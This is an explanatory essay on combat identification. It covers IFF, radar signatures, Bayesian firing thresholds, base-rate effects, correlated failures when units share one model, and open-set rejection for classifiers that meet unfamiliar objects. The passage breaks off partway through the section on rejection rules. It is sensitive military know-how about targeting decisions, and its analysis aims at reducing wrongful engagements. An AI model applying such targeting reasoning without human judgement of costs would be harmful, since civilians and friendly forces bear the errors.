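# Combat identification errors and whether AI classification reduces or shifts them

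## What combat identification is and how it goes wrong

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected contact (an aircraft, vehicle, building or person) is friendly, hostile or neutral before anyone fires at it. Soldiers have always done this by eye. Since the Second World War they have also used coded radio signals and radar, and armed forces now add software that has learned to recognise targets from examples. *Counterair Operations*, a U.S. Air Force doctrine manual on control of the air, gives the definition that US forces share, which is a characterisation of detected objects that is accurate and "sufficient to support an engagement decision". This doesn't require certainty, and how much evidence is sufficient depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

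The same manual separates three levels of identification. The lowest is whether a contact is friend, foe or neutral, the next is the type of platform, and the highest is intent. Sensors can help a good deal with the first two, but people infer intent from behaviour.

### From detection to decision

After the 1991 Gulf War, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, how technology could reduce friendly fire. The agency's report, *Who Goes There* (1993), gives an account of the problem that still holds. Its third chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, breaks an attack into steps.

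The sequence begins with detecting an object, such as a movement among the trees or a blip on a radar screen. An operator or a computer then tracks the object by linking each new measurement to the last, so that all later evidence is attached to the same object. Tracking also preserves the object's identity. If a surveillance aircraft watches a fighter take off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that the fighter is hostile, and it keeps that label for as long as it is tracked. But the radar may lose the fighter when it passes close to a friendly aircraft or flies behind a mountain, and the echo that reappears is no longer linked to the earlier track.

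The next step is to gather evidence, usually by asking a series of narrowing questions. A gunner who sees a warm blob through a thermal sight first asks whether it is a rock or a vehicle, then whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a troop carrier, whether it is American or foreign and, if foreign, whether it belongs to an ally. The last question is often the hardest, and it matters most. Analysts of reconnaissance photographs have an easier task, because they can assume that vehicles parked deep inside an enemy country are enemy vehicles and only need to work out the type.

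The operator then labels the contact as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. Even a hostile label does not settle whether to fire, since the target may be out of range or a nearer one may be more dangerous. The rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may open fire, govern that decision. They also cover what to do about a contact that stays unknown.

### Three sources of evidence

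Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a cooperative method in which friendly transponders reply to a coded radio challenge. An interrogator, mounted with a radar antenna so that it points at one contact at a time, sends pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies at 1.09 gigahertz. In Mode 4, the military mode that the Office of Technology Assessment described, the challenge carries encrypted information. The transponder does not reply to a challenge that fails its check, which stops an enemy from tricking friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. Since about 2016, NATO members have been moving from Mode 4 to Mode 5, which also works by challenge and reply.

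A valid answer is strong evidence of a friend. Silence is weak evidence of anything, because so many different contacts produce it.

| Contact | Reply to the encrypted question | Reply to the civilian question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly aircraft, transponder working | Valid | Often switched off in war |
| Friendly aircraft, transponder broken or off | None | None |
| Airliner | None | Four-digit code |
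| Light aircraft without a transponder | None | None |
| Enemy aircraft | None, unless it can imitate a valid reply | None, or an imitated civilian code |

When an aircraft does not reply to an IFF signal, the operator cannot tell whether it is a friend with a dead transponder, a light aircraft or an enemy. Friendly pilots also sometimes turn off their IFF sets on purpose. Several experienced pilots told the agency that they had done so when entering enemy airspace in Vietnam, because they feared that an enemy or even a friendly signal would trigger a reply and reveal them. When one side dominates the air, most unidentified aircraft are probably its own, so the lack of a reply is a particularly bad reason to shoot.

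**Non-cooperative signatures** are traits that sensors can detect without the contact's cooperation, including its shape, heat, radio and radar emissions, and the fine structure of its radar echo. One technique identifies a jet's engine type. Radar waves enter the air intake, bounce off the spinning fan or compressor blades, and return slightly shifted in frequency, in a pattern specific to that type. This method can tell a fighter from a transport, but it can't reliably tell a military transport from a civilian one, because the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can carry the same engine.

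An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, which makes it some 300 metres long, so an aircraft appears as a blob. High-resolution radar, with pulses of a few nanoseconds, could pick out separate reflecting surfaces, and a computer could compare the pattern with a catalogue. The catalogue would need to include every aircraft that might turn up, from every angle and with every weapon load.

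Signatures can positively identify an enemy, which IFF cannot. But they identify the type of equipment, which indicates allegiance only when the two sides use different equipment. In the Gulf War, the United States' Syrian allies used the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France. Most of the IFF experts the agency interviewed thought that no single passive sensor would be adequate, though several combined might be.

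**Context** covers where friendly units have reported themselves, the direction the enemy is likely to come from, which corridors aircraft have orders to use, and how the contact behaves. Air defence relies heavily on it. Planners may close a strip of sky to all friendly aircraft so that missile crews can treat anything inside it as hostile, and leave corridors for friendly aircraft to pass through. An error in anyone's navigation or paperwork can then make the label wrong.

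Context can suggest that a vehicle is hostile when its signature suggests it is friendly, as happened in one near miss during the Gulf War. A group of American tanks was waiting for a second unit, which radio reports placed entirely behind them. Two Iraqi tanks crossed their front and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later, two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way, and every contextual sign suggested they were Iraqi. A gunner then noticed that his thermal sight showed the hot wheels typical of American infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to the second unit's scouts, who had got ahead of the tanks and were driving west while reporting that they were heading north.

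The gunner was unusual in looking for evidence against what he expected. The agency cites psychological tests in which people instead form a guess and then collect support for it. In May 1941, British torpedo bombers hunting the battleship *Bismarck* attacked the cruiser HMS *Sheffield*, which looked nothing like it, but their torpedoes missed.

### Two errors and the people who suffer them

Identification can fail in two ways. A *wrongful engagement*, or false positive, is an attack on a friend, civilian or neutral mistaken for an enemy. Examples include the shootdowns by Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and over Kuwait in 2026. A *missed threat*, or false negative, is an enemy mistaken for a friend or neutral and let through.

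A wrongful engagement harms people in or near the target, such as a friendly crew, the passengers of an airliner or a family in a house, while a missed threat harms the shooter, the shooter's comrades and whatever they were guarding. The person who decides whether to fire is far more exposed to harm from a missed threat, and so has a motive to fire when the evidence is weak.

Rules of engagement are deliberately based on the same comparison. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts two kinds of air defence. An aircraft carrier is a single, very valuable target, and one attacker that gets through can cripple it, so during hostilities the US Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area have further layers of defence behind them, so they can let a doubtful aircraft pass, and they assume that an unknown may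 be a friend until they have positive evidence that it is an enemy. The carrier therefore needs equipment that reliably recognises friends, while the area defenders need equipment that recognises enemies.

### What the Gulf War figures show

The best-known figures on friendly fire come from the 1991 Gulf War. It accounted for 35 of the 148 American combat deaths (24 per cent) and 72 of the 467 wounded (15 per cent). Military writers had long assumed that friendly fire caused about two per cent of casualties, so the figures caused alarm.

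The share jumped partly because the enemy killed so few Americans that friendly fire made up a large part of a small total, and partly because detection improved. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could prove cases that in an earlier war would have been attributed to the enemy. Recorded error rates depend on whether anyone can trace the shot. In the few earlier campaigns with careful casualty surveys, the Office of Technology Assessment found friendly-fire shares of at least ten per cent. The 24 per cent figure also counts only American dead, so it excludes civilians and the nine British soldiers whom American aircraft killed in their armoured vehicles.

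Some friendly fire results from poor coordination rather than misidentification. In a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentified targets accounted for 26 per cent and poor coordination for 45 per cent. RAND analysts examined 18 cases of friendly fire in 83 mock battles at the Army's desert training centre, where lasers replace ammunition. Half could have been avoided if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if he had known the position of single stray vehicles. He needed an IFF device only in the remaining sixth.

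Better identification could prevent more incidents than these shares suggest, because most incidents result from a chain of mistakes, and correcting any one of them prevents the outcome. Advocates of navigation equipment and advocates of IFF could therefore each truthfully claim to prevent 75 per cent of cases. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF eliminated friendly fire entirely. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but the result explains why the estimated benefits of different measures add up to more than the total number of incidents.

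Fear of friendly fire can also weaken defence against the enemy. In the Gulf War, commanders kept Patriot batteries under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. No aircraft were lost to friendly fire, despite numerous violations of the Army's air defence areas, but the Patriots contributed practically nothing to defence against aircraft. This was acceptable because the Iraqi air force was beaten so quickly, but it might not be against a stronger enemy. The agency drew total losses as a U-shaped curve. As precautions tighten, total losses first fall because friendly fire kills fewer people, then rise once the enemies who slip through kill more people than the precautions save. The curve is a sketch without data behind it, so it can't show which level of precaution would minimise losses.

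### When the label stays "unknown"

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 similarly requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

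The Navy's rule for its carriers is the opposite, and so is the habit of tank crews. In a tank duel, the crew that fires first has a large advantage, and hesitation can be fatal. *Avoiding Fratricide* says that a shooter who feels safe waits until he is nearly certain the target is an enemy, while one who feels in grave and immediate danger needs strong evidence that it is a *friend* to hold his fire, with a range of cases in between. Data from tank training are consistent with this. Friendly fire becomes rarer as the range shortens and targets grow easier to recognise, but it becomes common again at very short range, because crews only fight that close in a desperate melee. A recent attack has a similar effect. Air defence gunners whom "hostile" aircraft have just attacked in an exercise are much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

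The conflict with the treaty is clearest for people on the ground. It is less clear for a radar contact that does not respond, because Article 52 presumes civilian use only for objects that are normally civilian, and the operator does not know whether this one is. The presumption can apply only after some identification has succeeded.

### Where a classifier comes in

A trained classifier is a program that gives a new input a label and a score. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers on many labelled examples, such as thermal images of tanks or radar returns from known aircraft. It can be used at almost any step in the identification chain, including picking a contact out of the background, naming its type, rating its behaviour, and proposing "hostile" to the human who decides.

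The simplest kind is a *closed-set classifier*, which must give every input one of the labels in its training data. If it was trained on four types of aircraft, its four scores typically add up to one whatever the sensor is pointing at, so it labels a fifth type as one of the four, sometimes with a high score. Unlike a human operator, it can't label a contact "unknown" unless its designers add a way to reject an input. This limitation matters most for contacts that nobody planned for (unknown unknowns).

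Where an identification device sits in the chain of checks matters as much as how accurate it is. *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that human eyes and common sense already prevent most friendly fire. A device that is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore adequate as a final check added to existing procedures, but would be disastrous as a replacement for them.

A classifier *reduces* errors if, over the same contacts, the forces that use it commit fewer wrongful engagements without letting more threats through, or let fewer threats through without committing more wrongful engagements. It *shifts* them if fewer errors of one kind or from one source are offset by more of another. For example, crews may hold fire more often, so that fewer friendly troops die but more enemies get past. The software may recognise friendly vehicles very well but civilian ones badly. Or gunners may misread fewer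 thermal images but act on wrong labels from further up the chain, which they have neither the time nor the means to check. A force that tracked only friendly fire could mistake a shift towards civilian victims for an improvement.

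## Error rates, error counts and decision thresholds

Probability theory can show the consequences of a classifier's known accuracy, but not how accurate any real classifier is. For example, it can show how a classifier that is more accurate than human operators on every measure can still wrongly label more people as hostile.

### When the evidence is strong enough to fire

Evidence about a contact changes the odds that it is hostile. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written with odds:

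odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds that a contact is hostile, before any evidence, come from the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile. If that share is 5 per cent, the odds are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is for a hostile contact than for a non-hostile one. If operators call out "hostile" for 80 per cent of hostile contacts and 4 per cent of the rest, the ratio is 20. A "hostile" call therefore multiplies the odds by 20, making them 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 per cent. Nearly half of the "hostile" calls are wrong, even though operators mislabel only 4 per cent of non-hostile contacts.

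Whether 51 per cent is enough to fire on depends on what each error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle for machine learning, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Let P be the probability that the contact is hostile, C1 the cost of a wrongful engagement and C2 the cost of a missed threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C1, and holding fire has an expected cost of P × C2. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice only when

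P > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a crew considers a wrongful engagement nine times as bad as a missed threat, its threshold should be 0.9. If it considers them equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5, and if it considers a missed threat nine times as bad, 0.1. The US Navy's rule for defending its carriers roughly corresponds to a low threshold, and the more patient rule for defending a wide area to a high one. The harm from each kind of error can also differ from contact to contact, in which case, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out, each contact needs its own threshold. An air defence crew might want a higher one near an airline route.

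The formula takes the two costs as given. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied it to combat identification for the Pentagon's missile defence planners and concluded that the costs would always rest partly on commanders' judgement. Commanders have to weigh what an attacker might be carrying, how vulnerable its likely targets are, and the military and political consequences of killing friends. The formula does not prevent them from undervaluing the lives of foreign civilians.

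Ralston's worked example shows how demanding the rule can be. He imagined four sources of identification (an IFF set, a radar that reads signatures, a human observer and a data network) and made up plausible error rates for each. He assumed that nine in ten contacts were friendly, and that upgrading a contact from "unknown, assume enemy" to "hostile" did nine times as much harm if it was a friend as it did good if it was an enemy. The evidence for "hostile" then has to be 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Of the 54 combinations of readings, only two are that strong. In both, the IFF set gets no reply, the observer and the radar both report an enemy, and the data network doesn't report a friend. The system therefore calls only 13 per cent of enemies "hostile", along with 0.06 per cent of friends.

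He then raised the friendly share to 99 per cent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The required ratio rises to 891, but the strongest combination of sensor readings reaches only 270, so the policy that minimizes expected loss is never to declare anything hostile.

The thresholds in this calculation depend only on how harmful each kind of error is and on the base rate, not on sensor quality. A better classifier therefore doesn't justify firing with less certainty. With one, more of the real enemies will meet the same threshold.

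All of this requires a *calibrated* classifier, one whose scores match how often contacts are actually hostile. Of the contacts it scores at 0.9, for example, nine in ten should be hostile. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees any error rate when the scores are overconfident.

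A classifier can be well calibrated in training and badly calibrated in the field because the base rate has changed. Engineers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class. If half the training contacts were hostile, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 5 per cent of contacts are hostile, a contact with that score has about a 32 per cent probability of being hostile. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for turning scores into probabilities, gives the correction, which is to adjust the threshold for both the new base rate and the relative harm of each kind of error. With a 5 per cent base rate, and if wrongly labelling a contact hostile is nine times as bad as missing a hostile one, the crew should wait for a score above 0.994. An operator who sees "92 per cent hostile" on a screen can't tell whether anyone has made that correction.

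### Moving the curve and moving along it

Every identification system has to trade the two errors against each other, and a curve can show this trade-off. The horizontal axis gives the share of friendly contacts called hostile, and the vertical axis gives the share of hostile contacts called hostile. Ralston builds the curve by ranking every combination of sensor readings by its likelihood ratio. A force that never declares anything hostile is at the bottom left corner, with no friendly fire and no defence. If it fires only on the combination that most strongly indicates an enemy, it moves up a little and very slightly to the right. As it adds the next strongest combinations in turn, it moves along the curve until it fires at everything and reaches the top right corner. For each point on the curve, no other rule using the same sensors catches more enemies without also hitting more friends.

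Changing the threshold moves the force along this curve, which reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the force needs better evidence, which gives it a better curve. Ralston produced a better curve by adding three more invented sources to his original four. The new sources covered whether the contact kept to its assigned flight corridor, where it took off and whether it had done anything hostile. With thresholds set so that each system declared half of all enemies hostile, the share of friends declared hostile fell from about 1 per cent with four sources to 0.2 per cent with seven. None of the new sources was especially good, but they helped because he assumed that their errors were independent of the other sources' errors.

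A third label, "undeclared", can make both error rates look low. Ralston tried a rule under which no more than 1 per cent of friends could be labelled "hostile" and no more than 1 per cent of enemies "friend". Even mediocre sensors can meet this rule, but they leave a large fraction of contacts unidentified, and someone still has to decide how to handle them. A test report that counts only errors among declared contacts therefore leaves out much of the problem.

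If someone claims that a classifier has cut wrongful engagements without giving a figure for missed threats, the improvement could have come from a stricter threshold for engaging, which the force could have adopted without the classifier.

### A thousand contacts

Suppose operators examine 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are hostile. They catch 80 per cent of the hostile contacts and wrongly flag as hostile 4 per cent of the other 950, which is 38 people or platforms. A classifier examining the same contacts catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, which is 19. In this invented example, the classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is on a better curve and, by the definition used here, reduces errors.

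Because it is faster, the force now uses it to examine 3,000 contacts.

| Case | Hostile contacts | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of "hostile" calls that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators, 1,000 contacts | 50 | 40 | 10 | 38 | 51% |
| Classifier, 1,000 contacts | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 19 | 71% |
| Classifier, 3,000 contacts | 150 | 142.5 | 7.5 | 57 | 71% |
| Classifier, 1,000 contacts, 1% hostile | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 32% |

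The wrongful-flag rate has halved, but the volume has tripled, so the number of wrongful flags has risen by half, from 38 to 57. A spokesman could honestly cite either the lower rate or the higher count. To keep the count at 38 with the tripled volume, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.3 per cent.

Whether the larger number of wrong flags is acceptable depends on what used to happen to the other 2,000 contacts. Suppose nobody looked at them and the 100 hostile ones got through. Before the classifier, the force wrongly flagged 38 contacts and missed 110 threats. Afterwards it wrongly flags 57 and misses seven or eight. If every flag leads to an attack, the force makes 19 more wrongful engagements and misses about 102 fewer threats. This reduces total harm only if a wrongful engagement is less than about 5.4 times as bad as a missed threat. If it is 9 times as bad, total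 harm rises, even though the classifier is less likely than the operators to misidentify any given contact.

The trade-off is probably worse than this in practice. Operators who are short of time look first at the most suspicious contacts, so a smaller share of the ones they leave out will tend to be hostile. If only 1 per cent of the extra 2,000 contacts are hostile, the classifier finds 19 of those 20 and wrongly flags about 40 others.

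The last row of the table shows the effect of the base rate alone. The classifier is as accurate as before, but 10 of the thousand contacts are hostile instead of 50, so the share of its "hostile" calls that are correct drops from about 71 per cent to about 32 per cent. An operator who learned to trust those calls during heavy fighting would be wrong to trust them as much in a quiet week.

Real base rates can be far lower. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie gave the invented classifier one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile, it would raise about 820 false alarms and catch eight or nine missiles, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. This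 is only an illustration, because no battery sees every sortie, but it shows why a classifier with 98 per cent accuracy can be useless against a rare threat.

A stricter criterion reduces false flags but can eventually reduce correct ones too. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag a person who matches at least a minimum number of attributes in a target profile. As the minimum rises, false flags fall very quickly once it passes the number that an innocent person matches by chance. Correct flags hold steady until the minimum passes the number that a real target typically matches, and then they fall too. The share of flags that are correct approaches 100 per cent only when the system flags almost nobody.

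Even a tiny error rate makes at least one error nearly certain over enough decisions. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a visual inspection system that classifies about 95 per cent of images correctly but has to examine up to 30 images per item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item with 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent.

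The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the Gulf War, 24 per cent of American combat deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that some would prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths, which numbered 20,000 or more and would give a rate well under 1 per cent. The agency thought this comparison made more sense in a war for survival, where relative attrition helps to decide who wins. It thought the comparison with American losses made more sense in a smaller war, where the question is how many lives will be lost in winning. A record such as the one for American strikes in Somalia therefore needs both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians.

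### Errors that happen together

If 100 air defence units each see a friendly aircraft, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an enemy, one unit will err on average. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more units err is about one in 13 million. If all 100 units instead use the same model on the same input, with the same 1 per cent error rate, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all err together. The average is still one error per 100 identifications, so the two cases look the same in a test that reports only average accuracy.

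Real units' errors are partly independent, since the units see a contact from different angles with different sensors. But models that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) measures this by the probability that all of a group of models misclassify the same case. If each model learns from its own independent data and is wrong about a case with probability q, then k models are all wrong with probability q to the power k. Two independent checks that each fail 1 per cent of the time both fail once in 10,000 cases. If the second check runs a copy of the first model on the same input, both fail once in 100 cases, so the second check adds confidence without catching any errors.

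Operators can make the same mistake without a shared model. Ralston points out that an identification received over a data network may already reflect an earlier sighting or an electronic check similar to the one the local unit has just made. If a radar reading is six times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, a unit that counts it twice, once from its own radar and once from the network, will act as if the evidence were 36 times as likely from an enemy.

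Cohen and colleagues distinguish two causes of joint failure. Sometimes models fail because of chance in the training procedure, and retraining with different random settings can produce a model that gets the case right. At other times the training data contain nothing that would allow any model to get it right, and retraining on the same data won't help much. Suppose one in a thousand of the contacts that engineers draw examples from is a certain type of civilian vehicle. A training set of 1,000 examples then has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these vehicles, and engineers would need about 4,600 examples to bring that chance below 1 per cent. Buyers whose models were trained on the same set would all share any such gap.

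In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model of firms that screen job applicants. They found that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of the firms' decisions as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each firm taken alone. This happens because the firms choose among the same applicants, so the result doesn't carry over directly to units that each judge whether a contact is hostile.

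Some of the alarm about shared models is overdone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a fault in a single model is easier to find and correct than faults scattered across many. One update can repair every unit, provided that somebody notices the fault in time. Their other argument, that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, applies less well to combat identification. There, each contact is judged against a threshold and no total is fixed in advance, and they accept that shared and separate algorithms give different totals under a fixed threshold.

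Shared errors can protect an individual contact. Suppose a friendly aircraft passes 100 units, any one of which can shoot it down alone. If each unit has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one misidentifies the aircraft is 63 per cent. If all the units share a model and see the same thing, the chance is 1 per cent. Independent errors are therefore safer when units have to agree before anyone fires, but more dangerous when each can fire alone. A shared model always adds the risk that many units will make the same error, attacking friends or letting enemies through, before anyone understands why.

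Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, applies this argument to the military in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He contrasts the 2003 Patriot failure, which he locates in a single battery's identification system, with a future failure repeated at every node that runs the same model. The article is an opinion piece based on hypothetical scenarios, and he probably overstates the contrast, because batteries with the same conventional software can also repeat a fault.

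### Spending accuracy on restraint

A force with a better classifier does not have to attack more. It could keep the number of contacts the same and raise the threshold. Suppose the scores in the thousand-contact example follow two bell curves of equal width, one for hostile contacts and one for the rest. If the classifier were set to catch 80 per cent of threats, as the operators did, it would wrongly flag about two contacts, compared with their 38. If a wrong flag counts as nine times as bad as a missed threat, the best setting is stricter, catching about 68 per cent of threats and wrongly flagging fewer than one of the 950 non-hostile contacts. But if only the threshold changed and the same classifier were set to catch 99 per cent of threats, it would wrongly flag 81 contacts, more than twice as many as the operators did.

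A force can also change how harmful each error is. The Brookings article describes a proposal for "tactical patience" by Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses. Losing an unmanned platform kills no one, so it can move closer and look again where a crew might fire in self-defence. A missed threat is then less harmful, which raises the probability needed to fire. If a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as losing the machine, the threshold is 0.99. The extra look also produces new evidence, which improves the curve. The argument is weaker when the missed threat endangers something other than the machine, such as a town or a ship.

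Some software could help without proposing targets. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in military teams that include AI, draws on Lewis's review of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The uses he identified include alerts that civilians have moved into an area and alerts that operators may have lost track of which vehicle holds their target. A false alarm usually causes a delay. A missed alarm leaves the crew no worse informed than they would be without the software, unless they have come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are there.

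In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment expected reliable identification to allow new tactics, including faster attacks on strong points and closer air support. It also observed that many friendly-fire attacks in the Gulf War came from shooters who fired quickly although they were in no imminent danger, and that a force that can outrange its enemy can often safely wait. It wasn't sure that waiting would always save lives, since a slower advance might have caused the encirclement of the Iraqi army to fail. Whether forces use better identification to attack faster or to wait longer depends on orders and incentives, which a classifier's accuracy figures don't measure.

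### Six ways errors can shift

Each of these shifts can hide behind an improvement in some honest statistic:

- Errors can move between wrongful engagements and missed threats when someone changes the threshold. Only figures for both will reveal it.
- They can move between victims, such as from friendly crews to civilians, while overall accuracy goes up.
- One kind of mistake can replace another. Stadelmann and colleagues expect machine errors to look nonsensical to people, so crews trained to catch each other's slips may not be looking for them.
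- The mistake can move to an earlier stage, before the label reaches the person who fires.
- Scattered errors can become simultaneous ones, with the same average. This shows up only in tests that compare how different units fail on the same input.
- A lower error rate can come with a higher volume of decisions, so that more people suffer from a system that is wrong less often.

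## Objects the classifier was never trained on

A classifier's measured error rates apply to the kinds of object in the test. In use, it will also encounter other kinds, such as a new drone, a truck with home-made armour, or a farm machine missing from the training images. Higher accuracy on familiar objects doesn't help with these unless the system can also detect that they are unfamiliar, which a closed-set classifier can't do.

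### Two meanings of "unknown"

Radar operators have long marked contacts they can't identify as "unknown". The operator then knows that identification has failed, and can look again, call the aircraft by radio or watch where it goes. Such a contact is a *known unknown*. An *unknown unknown* is a contact of a kind that nobody provided for, which the system confidently labels as something familiar. An operator who sees "tank, 94 per cent" has no reason to check further. The difference also matters in law, because Additional Protocol I protects people when their status is in doubt, and a crew that believes a wrong label has no doubt about their status.

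Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002, and engineers have since borrowed it. Rueß and Burton (2022) quote him at the head of *Safe AI*. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) defines the terms for software. A known unknown is an event that the designers expected and wrote software to handle, and an unknown unknown is one that they did not expect and cannot handle. By these definitions, the same unfamiliar drone can be a known unknown to one system and an unknown unknown to another.

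Machine-learning researchers use "known unknown" a little differently. *Open Set Audio Classification Using Autoencoders Trained on Few Data* uses the term for classes that engineers include in training only as examples of what to reject. A classifier that rejects such objects has been trained on them, so its success is weak evidence of how it will handle objects missing from the training data.

*Known Unknowns* is Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on data problems in military autonomous systems. The phrase suits the position of a commander, who can be sure that a system will meet inputs unlike its training data but can't list them in advance.

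Sharma and Raglin (2021), of the US Army Research Laboratory, applied this vocabulary to identification in *Image-Audio Encoding to Improve C2 Decision-Making in Multi-Domain Environment*. The paper starts from the problem of sorting networked battlefield devices into red (enemy), gray (neutral) and blue (friendly) when an enemy may imitate a friendly device or tamper with its data. In their experiment, however, they only trained networks to tell apart pictures of army bases, bamboo forests and desert roads, and they left the friend-or-foe problem to future work. They held no kind of scene out of training, so the 92 per cent accuracy they report on images covers only familiar classes.

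### Why an unfamiliar object gets a confident label

A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each of its labels. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(label) = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a network trained only on tanks, trucks and cars is shown a combine harvester, and its raw scores are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the network labels the harvester a tank with a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 94 per cent.

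That figure is the probability of a tank *given that the object is a tank, a truck or a car*. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the object is any of the three, the probability of a tank is only 0.94 × 0.5, or 47 per cent, even if the network's figure is correct. The network does not estimate that second factor. Careful calibration doesn't solve this if the calibration test included only tanks, trucks and cars.

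Softmax also discards the overall strength of the evidence. If the harvester had scored −6, −9 and −10, a sign that it matched none of the labels well, the network would still have given "tank" a probability of 94 per cent, because subtracting 10 from every score cancels out of the formula.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured a version of this failure in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected by a moving platform. Of 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network was trained on 30 at viewing angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and on the other ten at 15 degrees only. It then had to identify vehicles seen at 60 degrees. The test was repeated with different groups of ten until every type had been left out of the 60-degree training data.

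The network classified only 9.0 per cent of the images of missing types correctly, and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60 degrees. Those 30 types therefore accounted for about 98 per cent of its errors, compared with roughly three quarters under random guessing. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, it classified 22.4 per cent of images of the same vehicles correctly, so adding those images for most types reduced its accuracy on the rest. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the appearance of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

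A user would have had trouble noticing this, because the network correctly identified 68.6 per cent of the images of the 30 library types at the same angle. The effect was much weaker when the training and testing angles were closer. When trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, the network assigned only 26.4 per cent of the missing types' images to library types.

These vehicles were not completely new to the network, which had been trained on images of all of them from another angle, and it had no option to reject an image. Shaya also calls the errors confident but reports no confidence scores. The experiment does show that when the training data have a gap, the network mislabels vehicles with other names from its library. If those names include military vehicles, some civilian vehicles will be labeled as military.

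### Rules for rejecting an input

*Open-set recognition* is classification with one more possible answer, "none of the known classes". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which identifies drones by their radio signals, formally defines the goal as giving every object from a known class its correct label and every other object the label "unknown". The main difficulty, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), is that the known classes are few and the space of everything else is enormous.

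The simplest rule is a threshold on confidence. The system reports the top label if its softmax probability is at least some value t, and "unknown" otherwise. With t at 0.9, the system labels the harvester a tank. Raising t to 0.95 makes the system reject the harvester, along with every real tank that scores between 0.9 and 0.95, perhaps because trees half hide the vehicle. Both an unfamiliar object and a poor view of a familiar one can produce a low top score, and the rule can't separate the two cases.

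An energy threshold uses the information that softmax discards. The energy of an input is

E = −log(sum of e^(score) over all labels)

and the system rejects the input if E is too high. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −4.1, while −6, −9 and −10 give about +5.9. The rule can therefore separate two inputs that softmax treats as identical. It still accepts an unfamiliar object that produces high raw scores.

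Distance rules work on *features*, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before it scores the labels. Engineers find the average features of each known class and reject a new object if it is too far from all of them:

reject if the smallest distance from the object's features to any class average > d

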